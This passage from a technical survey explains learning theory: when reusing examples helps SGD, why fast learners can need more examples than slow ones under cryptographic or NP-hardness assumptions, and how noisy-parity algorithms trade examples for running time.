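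They also found that the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, M times L, between a larger model and more steps is the same for one pass and for many, and so is the resulting error. For the jump example, the best division of 10¹⁰ operations is 100 weights and 10⁸ steps, which brings the error to about 0.01. The one-pass learner uses 10⁸ examples to reach that error, while the multi-pass learner uses 10⁴.

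In simulations with α = 2 and r = 1/8, the error should in theory fall as n^(−0.25) for one pass over the examples and n^(−0.33) for many, and the fitted exponents were close to both. Once there were so many examples that the model's size limited the error, one pass did as well as many.

The many passes are needed partly because the learner uses SGD. If the jump example has already been reduced to the 100 directions that matter, the least-squares filter needs one pass over 10⁴ examples, with 100² operations on each. This takes 10⁸ operations in total, compared with 10¹⁰ for SGD. The filter keeps a table of how the features vary together and uses it to make larger corrections in directions where they vary little, whereas SGD uses one step size for all directions. A learner that can perform 10⁴ operations per example would do better to use them for one filter update than for 100 SGD steps.

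### When a second pass does harm

These guarantees are for squared error, which is a smooth function of the weights, but the penalty in a support vector machine has a kink at the point where an example is just far enough on the correct side. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex problems that allow kinks. With a step size proportional to 1/√n, one pass reduces the excess error to order 1/√n, which is the best possible. They constructed problems on which a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess error to a constant that does not depend on n.

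On the first pass, every example is new, so the corrections are unbiased. On the second pass, the weights already depend on the examples, so the corrections are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The overfitting construction is a worst case, and smooth problems overfit at a different rate. Still, the best step size for one pass may be wrong for two, so a learner that adds passes has to tune it again.

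### Finding a hidden direction

In least squares the features are given and the learner only has to weight them. A neural network also has to find useful features, and using each example a second time can then make a much larger difference. Theorists study this with single-index models. The input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = g(z), where z is the component of x along one hidden direction and g is some function. The learner has to find this direction, and on the order of d examples are enough if running time is unlimited.

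One-pass SGD starts from a random direction. In d dimensions, a random direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden one, where 1 means that they coincide. For d = 10,000 that is about 0.01. How quickly SGD improves on this depends on how g correlates with a sequence of polynomials, called the Hermite polynomials:

z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and so on.

The information exponent of g is the position of the first polynomial in the list that correlates with g. If g is an increasing function, such as the S-shaped tanh, it correlates with z, so its exponent is 1. The square z² does not correlate with z, because positive and negative values cancel, but it does correlate with z² − 1, so its exponent is 2. For g(z) = z³ − 3z the exponent is 3. The average of y·z is then E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, so the linear correlation between label and input gives no information about the hidden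 direction.

If the exponent is k, the average pull of one SGD step towards the hidden direction is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1. With an overlap of 0.01, the pull is at full strength for exponent 1, a hundredth of that for exponent 2, and a ten-thousandth for exponent 3. Each step is also noisy, and the weaker the pull, the smaller the steps have to be for the noise to average out. Together, these effects mean that one-pass SGD needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples when k is 3 or more. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) gives a lower bound of the same size for ordinary SGD. Many earlier proofs analysed a version that rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step.

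| Target g(z) | Information exponent | Order of examples for one-pass SGD | With d = 10,000 | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | d | 10⁴ | 1 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 10⁸ | 1 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 10¹² | 2 |

The last column gives a second measure of difficulty, the generative exponent, from *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024). A learner can change the labels before using them, for example by squaring them, and the generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any such change can produce. For y = z³ − 3z, cubing the labels lowers the information exponent to 1, because the average of y³·z is 324, while the average of y·z is zero. After that change, the target is as easy to find as tanh. The generative exponent of a polynomial is never above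 2, however high its information exponent.

### How a second step changes the label

SGD with the squared error never cubes a label, because the label enters each correction only as a multiplier. Three papers from 2024 show that taking two steps in a row on the same examples overcomes this limit.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain the mechanism with a single neuron, which computes σ(w·x) for some function σ. To keep the formulas short, let the weights w start at zero, and keep only the part of the correction that involves the label. The first step on an example (x, y) sets

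w = γσ′(0)·y·x,

so the weights now contain the label. The second step on the same example adds γ·y·σ′(w·x)·x, and here w·x equals γσ′(0)‖x‖²·y. The squared length of x is about d, so if γ is about 1/d, the neuron's input is roughly a constant times y. The correction is therefore proportional to y·σ′(cy) for some constant c. If σ′ includes a squared term, the correction includes y³, and the learner has in effect cubed the label.

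With a fresh example instead, w·x would be close to zero and unrelated to the new label, because the weights would hold the label of the previous example and two random inputs in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, demonstrated the effect with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. On z³ − 3z, two gradient steps on one batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction. Taking each step on a new batch gave no clear overlap, even though it used more data. On tanh both methods worked. On z⁴ − 6z² + 3 neither did, because the function takes the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the labels can make them correlate with z.

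Lee and colleagues went further and proved that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial g to a small error on new data from about d examples, up to powers of log d, when SGD reuses its batches. In their experiment with z³ − 3z and a network of 1,024 neurons, one-pass SGD did not find the direction even with more than d² examples, while gradient descent on a fixed set of about d examples reached a low error. The gradient descent run took 16,384 steps on the same batch, so it used far more computation per example than the two steps in the mechanism.

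In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied a learner that takes two steps on each example as it arrives and then discards it, so it would work on a stream without storing examples. They proved that this learner finds the hidden direction for any polynomial g from order d·log²d examples. For z³ − 3z and d = 10,000, that is about 10⁶ examples instead of 10⁸, ignoring constants, with twice the computation on each example. In the least-squares case, doubling the number of steps only halved the number of examples.

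The gain has limits. Arnaboldi and colleagues list exceptions among targets with several hidden directions, including products of a few ±1 inputs like the six-number task of Liu and colleagues. Some functions of a single direction also have a generative exponent above 2. It is 4 for g(z) = z²·exp(−z²), according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). For such a function, Lee and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of d³ examples, and Damian and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time method can learn it from fewer than about d². *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds large gaps at high noise levels even for targets whose low generative exponent suggests they are easy.

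### Getting the same gain in one pass

If the second step helps by transforming the label, the designer could transform the label directly. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists several methods that do this before running SGD. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) report from earlier work that one-pass SGD with a different loss function also works. Kovačević and colleagues object that a method using each example exactly twice can be rewritten as a one-pass method with a modified loss, so it does not show that repetition itself helps.

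The objection seems right, and it matters because a learner on a tight budget could get the same gain from one step per example by changing the loss. Averaging the loss over nearby weights instead, as in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023), brings a smaller gain. It reduces the number of examples needed in one pass from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2).

Tsiolis and colleagues add a third way, called alternating SGD. For each example, it first corrects the network's output layer and then uses the corrected output layer to update the first layer. The first-layer update then includes the square of the label, and the square of z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 2. The number of examples needed depends on the step size in the output layer. With d = 10,000 and a step size of 0.01 or less, the method needs about 10⁸ examples, no better than plain SGD. At 0.1 it needs about 10⁶,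 and at a step size near 1 about 10⁴, ignoring logarithms. In a simulation in 50 dimensions, the number of examples needed likewise did not improve until the step size passed a threshold, then fell steadily.

Using each batch twice has a similar threshold for step size. If the first of the two steps is too small, the weights hold too little information about the label for the second step to transform it, and the learner does twice the computation without learning more. This may also explain why, as Tsiolis and colleagues point out, the best guarantees for gradient descent with infinitely small steps still depend on the information exponent, even though it reuses the whole dataset continuously.

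### Many passes over the same batch

A second step or a changed loss doesn't help with z², because its generative exponent is already 2. One-pass SGD needs on the order of d log d examples to learn it, while the statistical limit is of order d. The extra logarithm arises because the overlap begins at about 1/√d and grows by a constant factor with every d examples or so, so it takes about log d rounds of fresh examples to become large. GD could in principle reuse the same examples in every round. Kovačević and colleagues showed that this works for a capped square, and also showed what goes wrong without the cap.

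They first looked at GD that maximises the correlation between the labels and the neuron's output, with weights of fixed length. On the plain square, it gains nothing over one-pass SGD. Each step multiplies the weights by a fixed d-by-d matrix, built from the examples, and rescales them, so over many steps the weights turn towards whichever direction the matrix stretches most. With unlimited data, the matrix stretches the hidden direction by a factor of 6 and all perpendicular directions by 2. With n examples, each one also stretches the direction of its own input, by an amount proportional to its label times d/n. The largest of n labels is on the order of log n, so unless n is at least of order d log d, the example with that label can outweigh the hidden direction. GD then converges to a direction unrelated to the target, however long it runs.

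Capping the square at some maximum M removes these outliers. When the capped function is both the target and the neuron's activation, GD's overlap with the hidden direction approaches 1 as M and n/d grow. One-pass SGD still needs d log d examples, because the capped function still has an information exponent of 2. In simulations, the number of examples per dimension that GD needed grew in line with log d for the plain square but hardly depended on d for the capped one.

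This first result gives no running time for GD. For a second result, Kovačević and colleagues switched to the squared error and started GD from very small weights. In a search phase of about log d steps, the weights grow and turn towards the hidden direction while still too small for the cap to matter. After that, the distance to the exact answer shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

The theorem alone doesn't show that repeated passes save examples at any realistic size. Its guarantee for GD requires at least a constant times M⁴·d examples. For M = 8, the cap used in the simulations, M⁴ is about 4,000, while log d is only about 9 when d is 10,000. In the simulations, though, GD succeeded with 10 examples per dimension. The proof that one-pass SGD needs d log d examples covers step sizes up to about 1/d, the largest considered stable in the analysis, but not every batch size and schedule.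 Kovačević and colleagues leave open whether many passes would save more on targets with a higher information exponent.

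## Why can a fast learner need more examples than a slow one?

One-pass SGD needs on the order of d² examples to learn z³ − 3z, but taking two steps on each example reduces that to about d, so the extra examples are due to the one-pass method. On some other tasks, there may be no polynomial-time method that can learn from as few examples as a slower one.

### Three kinds of spam

Suppose a message is spam if it meets every condition on at least one of three lists: "contains 'prize' and comes from an unknown sender", "contains 'invoice' and has an attachment", and "contains a link and has no greeting". This rule is a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, which is an OR of three ANDs.

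With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ possible lists, so there are at most 3³ⁿ rules made of three lists. For n = 100, the natural logarithm of that number is about 330. The bound for finite classes grows with this logarithm and gives about 3,300 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The learner still has to find a rule that fits those examples, and exhaustive search could mean trying about 10¹⁴³ rules.

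There is probably no fast way to find a 3-term DNF formula that fits the examples. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) explains that no polynomial-time learner can return a good 3-term DNF formula for this task unless RP = NP, which most theorists doubt. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever answering "yes" wrongly.

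But the learner could return a different kind of rule. "(a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR (e AND f)" is true exactly when all eight ORs that take one condition from each pair, such as "a OR c OR e", are true. Every 3-term DNF formula can therefore be rewritten as a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses that each join at most three conditions with OR. A hundred features give 200 conditions, because each feature can be present or absent, and so at most 200³ = 8 million clauses. The learner can treat each clause as a new feature and use the fast method for simple mail rules, deleting every clause that a spam message violates. That takes about 8 million checks per spam message, a number that is polynomial in the number of features.

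The class of 3-CNF formulas is much larger, though. It has up to 2 to the power of 8 million members, and the logarithm of that is about 5.5 million. The same bound now gives 55 million examples, almost 17,000 times as many as before. (Counting each set of three conditions only once would cut this about sixfold.)

Theorists call a learner proper if it always returns a rule from the class it is learning, and improper if it may return any rule that is quick to evaluate. The fast 3-CNF method is improper, so someone who insists on a filter with three readable lists has to use a proper learner instead.

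The figures of 3,300 and 55 million examples are both upper bounds, so they do not prove that a fast learner needs more examples than a slow one. Any learner that can handle every 3-CNF formula needs on the order of n³ examples, but the 3-term DNF formulas are a small part of that class, and a different improper method might learn them quickly from a few thousand examples. In his survey of PAC learning, Servedio thinks a learner could conceivably learn k-term DNF formulas in time polynomial in both n and k. After four decades, however, the best known running time for constant k is still n^O(k).

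### Labels generated from a secret key

To prove that fast learners need more examples, we have to rule out every fast algorithm that needs as few examples as a slow one, including improper algorithms. *Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) does this for learning tasks built from cryptography.

One simple task uses a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits that no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips. Suppose the key has 100 bits and the string has a million. The designer divides the inputs into a million groups and gives every input in group i bit i of the string as its label. The class of possible labeling rules has one rule for each key.

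A learner with unlimited time can try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys and keep one that fits its examples. The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69, so about 720 examples are enough for ε = 0.1. A fast learner cannot work out the key, so it can only guess the labels of groups it has not seen. If all groups are equally common, it has to see about 80% of them to reach 10% error, which takes about 1.6 million examples. If most examples instead come from a single group, the number it needs also grows as 1/ε. In general, the slow learner needs on the order of n/ε examples and the fast one p(n)/ε, where the problem's designer can choose p to be any polynomial that is at least n.

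If a learner has a polynomial computation budget per example and receives polynomially many examples, its total running time is polynomial, so it also needs p(n)/ε examples.

In Decatur, Goldreich and Ron's main construction, a fast learner needs more examples than a slow one when all inputs are equally likely. Half of the inputs get their labels from a pseudorandom function, which computes a random-looking label for any input from a short key. A quarter contain the key in encoded form, spread thinly among inputs whose label is always 0. The last quarter is filler that sets how many examples the slow learner needs. A slow learner finds the key by searching for one that fits the labels in the first half. A fast learner doesn't have time for that search, so it has to collect the encoded key, which takes more examples because the key is spread so thinly.

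The code makes the number of examples predictable. It is an error-correcting code, so a learner that has most of the encoded bits can recover the whole key even if some are missing or wrong. It is also randomised so that a small enough fraction of the bits gives no information about the key, which means a fast learner with too few examples gains nothing from the bits it has. By making the encoded bits rarer, the designer can increase the number of examples a fast learner needs by almost any polynomial factor.

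Wrong labels can make a fast learner need more examples than a slow one. In one concept class studied by Decatur and colleagues, both learners need on the order of n⁴/ε examples when every label is correct. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the slow learner still needs on the order of n⁴/ε, but the fast learner needs on the order of n⁶/ε².

The rules in these classes are complicated programs. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio, 1998) showed that a gap can exist even for decision lists, which are chains of simple tests such as "if the message contains 'prize', it is spam; otherwise, if the sender is known, it is not; otherwise…". In a k-decision list, each test checks at most k features.

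In Servedio's class, each rule has a secret key, and the first half of a useful input is an encrypted form of that key. The second half gives a position in a long pseudorandom string generated from the key, and the label is the bit at that position. All other inputs have label 0. A learner with unlimited time needs only one example with label 1, because it can decrypt the key and work out the whole rule. A fast learner cannot decrypt the key, so it gets only one bit of the string from each useful example. With 100 features and k = 3, the string has 19,600 bits.

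The slow learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples, and the fast learner needs on the order of n^k/ε. This gap is close to the largest possible for a class of k-decision lists, because a known fast method learns every k-decision list from n^k/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Linear rules for short search queries

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, object that nobody would want to learn these cryptographic classes in practice. They looked for a gap in a more natural task, where the inputs have n features but at most three of them are non-zero, each being 1 or −1. For example, the features could be all the words in a language and the input a three-word search query, from which the learner predicts whether the user will click on an advertisement. The learner has to do almost as well as the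 best linear rule, which may itself make mistakes. (If some linear rule were perfect, finding it would be easy.)

Linear rules on n features have VC dimension n + 1, so a slow learner needs on the order of n/ε² examples. The simplest fast method keeps a table of every possible query of up to three words and predicts the most common label for each, which takes about n³/ε² examples. A better one groups the queries by their first word, which gives about n separate tasks with at most two remaining words. A fast learner can solve each task with about n/ε² examples, up to logarithms, so the total is about n²/ε².

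Daniely and colleagues also proved, under an assumption about random logic puzzles, that a fast learner needs more than order n/ε² examples. Under a stronger version of the assumption, even n^1.499/ε² are not enough. For a vocabulary of 100,000 words and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, a slow learner needs about 10 million examples, and a fast learner needs between 3 billion and a trillion under the stronger assumption. Daniely and colleagues conjecture that 3 billion is right. If queries have at most two words, fast and slow learners need the same number of examples, up to logarithmic factors.

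The puzzles are lists of clauses about n true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₄ is true". When the clauses are random and far outnumber the variables, almost certainly no assignment of truth values satisfies nearly all of them. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no fast algorithm can reliably confirm this when the number of clauses is a fixed multiple of n. He showed that, if he is right, the same is true for majority clauses, which require at least two of the three conditions to hold.

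Daniely and colleagues turn each majority clause in the puzzles into a learning example. The clause "at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₄ are true" becomes an input with 1, −1 and 1 in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the label 1. They then reverse all the signs, including the label's, with probability one half. An assignment of truth values corresponds to a linear rule with weights of 1 and −1, and the rule labels the example correctly exactly when the assignment satisfies the clause.

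The learner then gets a random 1% of the clauses, and its rule is tested on the whole list. If some assignment satisfies almost three quarters of the clauses, the learner has to return a rule with an error of about 27% or less. If the clauses are random, the labels of the unseen 99% are coin flips, and the rule's error will be about 48% or more. So a fast learner that needed this few examples could tell the two kinds of list apart, contrary to the assumption. The argument fails for a learner that needs many more examples, because it would see most of the list and could get a low error even on random clauses by memorising them.

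### Hiding the solution to a puzzle

The cryptographic gaps rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Like Feige's assumption, the existence of these functions is an average-case assumption, meaning that typical instances of some problem are hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it is difficult to use in learning theory, where a learner only has to do well on typical examples. In 2025, Blanc, Koch, Strassle and Tan showed how to derive gaps from NP-hardness in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*.

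The construction uses the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables makes a given formula true. Checking an assignment is quick, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The class has one rule for each formula φ. An input consists of a formula and a position i. The label is 0 if the formula is not φ, and otherwise it is bit i of an error-correcting encoding of the alphabetically first assignment that satisfies φ. If no assignment satisfies φ, every label is 0.

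For instance, let φ be "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)". Its first satisfying assignment is 010 (a false, b true, c false). With a toy code that repeats each bit three times, the encoded solution is 000111000. The input (φ, 5) then has label 1, (φ, 2) has label 0, and every input with a different formula has label 0. The real construction uses a code that corrects a constant fraction of errors.

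With unlimited time, a learner needs only one example with label 1. The example contains φ, so the learner can try all 2ⁿ assignments, find the first solution, encode it and predict every label correctly. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 30 examples are enough. If inputs with label 1 make up at least a tenth of the distribution, 30 examples will include one with probability above 95%. If they are rarer and the sample contains none, the learner can always answer 0 and be wrong less than a tenth of the time. The VC dimension of the class is 1 because two inputs with different formulas cannot both have label 1, and two inputs with the same formula can only have the labels in its encoded solution or two zeros.

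With on the order of n examples, the learner can remember the inputs labeled 1 and answer 0 for all others, without solving anything. If n is 100 and the encoded solution has 1,000 bits, there are at most 1,000 inputs to remember, and the bound for finite classes gives about 7,000 examples. The learner does little more than store and look up inputs, so its running time is proportional to the number of examples. The slow learner uses 30 examples and up to 10³⁰ steps.

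A fast learner that needs few examples could be used to solve SAT quickly. Suppose it needs m examples. To solve a formula φ, we pick m positions i at random and form the inputs (φ, i). We don't know their correct labels, which depend on the solution, but there are only 2ᵐ ways to label them, so we run the learner on each. If φ has a solution, one of the labellings is correct, and from it the learner will probably produce a rule that gets most of the encoded solution right. Error correction recovers the rest, and a quick check confirms that the result satisfies φ. If φ has no solution, the check always fails.

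With 20 examples, this takes about a million runs of the learner, even for a formula with 1,000 variables and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments. With m examples, the running time is about 2ᵐ times the learner's. The randomised exponential time hypothesis is that even randomised algorithms need time 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, to solve SAT in the worst case. If it is true, then for some small constant δ, no learner can succeed with δn examples in less than 2^(δn) time. So increasing the number of examples by a constant factor, from δn to some larger multiple of n, reduces the time needed from exponential to linear.

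The assumption that RP ≠ NP gives a smaller gap. It rules out polynomial-time learners that use on the order of log n examples, because there are only polynomially many ways to label that many examples. Under the stronger assumption that some problems with p(n)-bit solutions take time exponential in p(n), the gap is between a constant number of examples and p(n), for any polynomial p.

### What the gap has to do with RP and NP

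Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP = NP, a fast learner can usually match the statistical limit. Checking whether a rule fits the examples is easy, so finding one would be easy too. This argument applies to every class whose rules a fast program could list with the help of a solver for NP problems, which includes almost all the classes that theorists study.

The SAT class also has this property, and it gives the converse. If RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from a number of examples that depends only on its VC dimension. The VC dimension is always 1, so any such number would stay constant as n grows, and even log n examples are too few. Therefore RP = NP if and only if fast learners can always learn from a constant multiple of the VC dimension, for a fixed ε and δ.

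### Easier distributions and online learning

PAC learning requires success on every distribution of inputs, so the gap might depend on unusual ones. If all inputs are equally likely, the SAT class is trivial because almost every label is 0. The 2025 paper adapts the class by making the label depend only on the position i and not on the rest of the input, so every example reveals one bit of the encoded solution. Slow learners then need at most order n examples. Under the strong assumption about exponential time, fast learners need order p(n), which is n¹⁰⁰ if, for example, p(n) = n¹⁰⁰.

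A different objection is that some distributions are too complicated for any feasible process to produce. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class with exponentially large VC dimension that a fast learner can learn from polynomially many examples if a polynomial-size circuit could have generated the inputs. Such circuits can barely reach the set where the labels vary, except at a few points they have stored, and the learner can memorise the labels of those points. The VC dimension can therefore greatly overstate the number of examples needed in practice. This doesn't remove the SAT gap, because its hard distribution is easy to generate by fixing a formula and picking a position at random.

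The gap also appears in online learning, where the learner labels each input as it arrives, then receives the correct label, and tries to make few mistakes. On the SAT class, a slow learner makes at most one mistake. It answers 0 until that is wrong, then solves the formula it has just seen and answers correctly from then on. A fast learner keeps a sorted list of the inputs that turned out to have label 1. Its time per round is proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor, and it makes at most one mistake for each 1 in the encoded solution, or order n in total.

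If the randomised exponential time hypothesis holds, no learner can do much better without exponential time per round. An online learner that makes m mistakes can be converted into a PAC learner that uses about m/ε examples, so the earlier lower bound applies. On this class, limiting the time per round therefore adds on the order of n mistakes, but this number does not keep growing as the stream continues.

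### Tasks that stay slow with any amount of data

All of these classes become easy for a fast learner once it has enough examples. Other tasks may remain too hard for it however many examples it gets. In the pseudorandom generator task, a fast learner needs to see most of the groups, so if there are 2ⁿ groups instead of a million, no polynomial number of examples is enough. A pseudorandom function can provide the labels for that many groups, and a slow learner can still find the key from order n examples. Valiant pointed out in 1984 that such functions are impossible to learn in polynomial time. Theorists suspect that learning parities from noisy labels is also impossible in polynomial time, though that task allows several intermediate trade-offs between the number of examples and the running time.

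Tasks with a computational-statistical gap and intractable tasks can both be learned from few examples if computation is unlimited. More examples make fast learning possible only for tasks with a gap. For an intractable task, the learner needs a different source of information or a narrower class. Proving a gap also requires showing that some fast learner succeeds with more examples.

It has been easier to use NP-hardness to prove gaps between the numbers of examples that fast and slow learners need than to prove that a learning task is intractable. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed why intractability is difficult to prove this way. The usual proof would take a SAT formula, produce several sources of labelled examples, run a learner on each and use the learned rules to decide whether the formula has a solution. If such a proof worked for improper learners, the polynomial hierarchy,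 an infinite sequence of ever-larger complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which most theorists believe does not happen.

The 2025 proof has this form, but it only has to work for learners that use at most m examples. None of its sources follows a rule in the class, so a learner need not do well on them. But a batch of only m examples can match one of the rules by chance, and with on the order of 2ᵐ sources, one of the batches probably will. A learner that uses many more examples would almost never get a matching batch, so the proof doesn't cover it. The 2008 result therefore doesn't apply.

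Proofs of intractability from worst-case assumptions still apply only to learners that must return a particular kind of rule. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) studied formulas of size n that use AND and OR but not NOT. Under the randomised exponential time hypothesis, learning these formulas takes time n^Ω(log n), which is more than any polynomial, if the learner must return a circuit that also avoids NOT. This holds even if the circuit may be somewhat larger than any polynomial in n. Cavalar and colleagues consider such a result out of reach for now for learners that may return any rule.

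### What the proofs assume

All of these gaps depend on unproven assumptions. If RP = NP, fast learners can match the statistical limit on all of these problems, up to constant factors, so proving any of the gaps without assumptions would also prove that RP ≠ NP, which is one of the main open problems in computer science.

| Task | Examples, slow learner | Examples, fast learner | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
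| Labels generated from a key | n/ε | p(n)/ε, for any chosen polynomial p(n) ≥ n | One-way functions exist |
| A class of k-decision lists | 1/ε | n^k/ε | One-way permutations exist |
| Linear rules, at most three non-zero features | n/ε² | Between about n^1.5/ε² and n²/ε² | Random clauses are hard to refute, even when there are n^1.5 of them |
| Encoded SAT solution | 1/ε | n/ε | Randomised exponential time hypothesis |

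In each row, halving the error multiplies the number of examples by the same factor for both learners. The ratio between the two learners' example counts therefore grows with n but does not depend on the target error. In the jump example, by contrast, limiting a learner to one pass changed how quickly its error fell with the number of examples.

Progress in breaking codes would affect the rows differently. The theorem about the key-based class of Decatur and colleagues assumes only that some one-way function exists, so it would still hold if a particular cryptosystem were broken, though there would be one fewer candidate for that function. Only the version in which very shallow circuits can compute the rules relies on the security of RSA or of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

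The theorem about decision lists assumes that one-way permutations exist. These are one-way functions that pair every output with exactly one input of the same length. Servedio named three candidates in 1998: the RSA function, the discrete logarithm problem, and squaring modulo a product of two large primes. A fast factoring algorithm would break the RSA function and modular squaring, and a large quantum computer would break all three. If every candidate were broken, the theorem would still be true, but there would be little reason to believe its assumption.

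The other two rows don't depend on any cryptosystem, so fast factoring would not affect them. Undermining the result on linear rules would require a fast way to refute random clauses. The best known method already works once there are on the order of n^1.5 clauses, which is why the lower bound stops there. For the SAT class, an algorithm that solves every formula in less than exponential time would shrink the gap, but only a polynomial-time algorithm would remove it.

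## How does the number of examples needed fall as running time grows?

The gaps proved in PAC learning compare a learner with unlimited time to one limited to polynomial time. For some tasks, other methods take more than polynomial time but far less than exhaustive search, and they need an intermediate number of examples. The standard case is learning a parity from noisy labels.

### Finding a parity when some labels are wrong

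Suppose each input is a string of n random bits. The correct label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find those positions, but each label it receives is wrong with probability η, a constant below ½.

If every label were correct, the task would be easy. Adding two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a string whose correct label is the sum of the two labels under the same rule. With slightly more than n examples, Gaussian elimination (the usual method for solving linear equations) can write the string 100…0 as a sum of examples in about n³ steps. The sum of their labels then shows whether the first position is relevant. But that sum typically contains about n/2 examples, and the errors pile up. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove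 that a sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, each label added to a sum halves the sum's advantage over a coin flip. A sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time, and a sum of 50 is right with probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ above one half.

An exhaustive search avoids sums by trying all 2ⁿ sets of positions and keeping the one that agrees with the most labels. The right set agrees with about 75% of the labels and a wrong set with about 50%, so on the order of n examples are enough. For n = 100, the learner needs only about 1,000 examples, but it has to check 2¹⁰⁰ sets (about 10³⁰) against each one.

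Blum and colleagues use many examples to find short sums. For n = 100, the learner could divide each string into four blocks of 25 bits and draw 4 × 2²⁵ examples, about 134 million.

1. Sort the examples into groups that have the same last block. There are at most 2²⁵ groups, or about 34 million.
2. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others and discard it. The last blocks are identical, so they cancel and leave zeros. This uses up at most 34 million examples.
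3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. About 34 million examples remain, and their only non-zero bits are in the first block.
4. Look for the string 100…0. Only 34 million different strings are possible, so it turns up with a probability of about 63%.

Its label is the sum of just eight original labels, because each of the three rounds doubles the number of terms. This sum is correct with probability 0.502. The learner repeats the procedure on new examples until it has about a million such labels, then takes a majority vote. To test the other positions, it rotates the strings and runs the procedure again on the same examples.

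This takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ examples, with about 150 additions of 100-bit strings per example. The learner needs about 2 × 10¹¹ times as many examples as the exhaustive search, but total computation falls from about 10³³ checks to about 3 × 10¹⁶ additions.

Longer blocks need more examples in each batch, while more blocks make the sums longer and the votes less reliable. Blum and colleagues balance the two by using ½ log₂ n blocks of 2n/log₂ n bits each. The number of examples and the running time are then both 2^O(n/log n), where O(x) means at most a constant times x.

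In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky showed how to run a version of this algorithm on only n^(1+ε) examples, for any fixed ε above zero. The learner makes new examples by adding random groups of about n/log n old ones. There are more than 2ⁿ such groups, so the sums behave much like fresh random strings. Their labels are far noisier, however, so the learner must use fewer rounds of cancellation and longer blocks, which raises the running time to 2^O(n/log log n).

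| Method | Examples | Running time | Computation per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | order n | about 2ⁿ | about 2ⁿ |
| Lyubashevsky | n^(1+ε) | 2^O(n/log log n) | 2^O(n/log log n) |
| Blum and colleagues | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) | polynomial in n |

Modest computation per example is therefore enough to learn a noisy parity if the learner has an enormous number of examples. The same computation is not enough when examples are few, and no known method uses both polynomially many examples and polynomial running time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness proof on the assumption that no such method exists.

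It may be possible to make the method of Blum and colleagues faster, because much shorter sums than the ones it finds usually exist among the examples it collects. According to the paper, a fast way to find a sum within a constant factor of the shortest would reduce the time to 2^O(√n).

### Cheaper estimators as data accumulate

In Chandrasekaran and Jordan's estimation problems, each example is a noisy measurement of a signal, and the statistician uses cruder estimators as the number of measurements grows. *On statistics, computation and scalability* explains how to build such a sequence of estimators.

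The signal is a list of p numbers that belongs to some known set S. The statistician averages n measurements and then replaces the average with the nearest point in a convex set C that contains S. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) This removes noise, because most random errors push the average out of C. The expected squared error is at most

σ²g/n,

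where σ² is the variance of the noise and g measures how many directions lead from the true signal to other points of C. If C is the whole space, g equals p and the method removes no noise. A tight C gives a small g, but finding the nearest point in it may take very long. A looser C with a simple shape makes the calculation fast and raises g, and the statistician compensates with more measurements.

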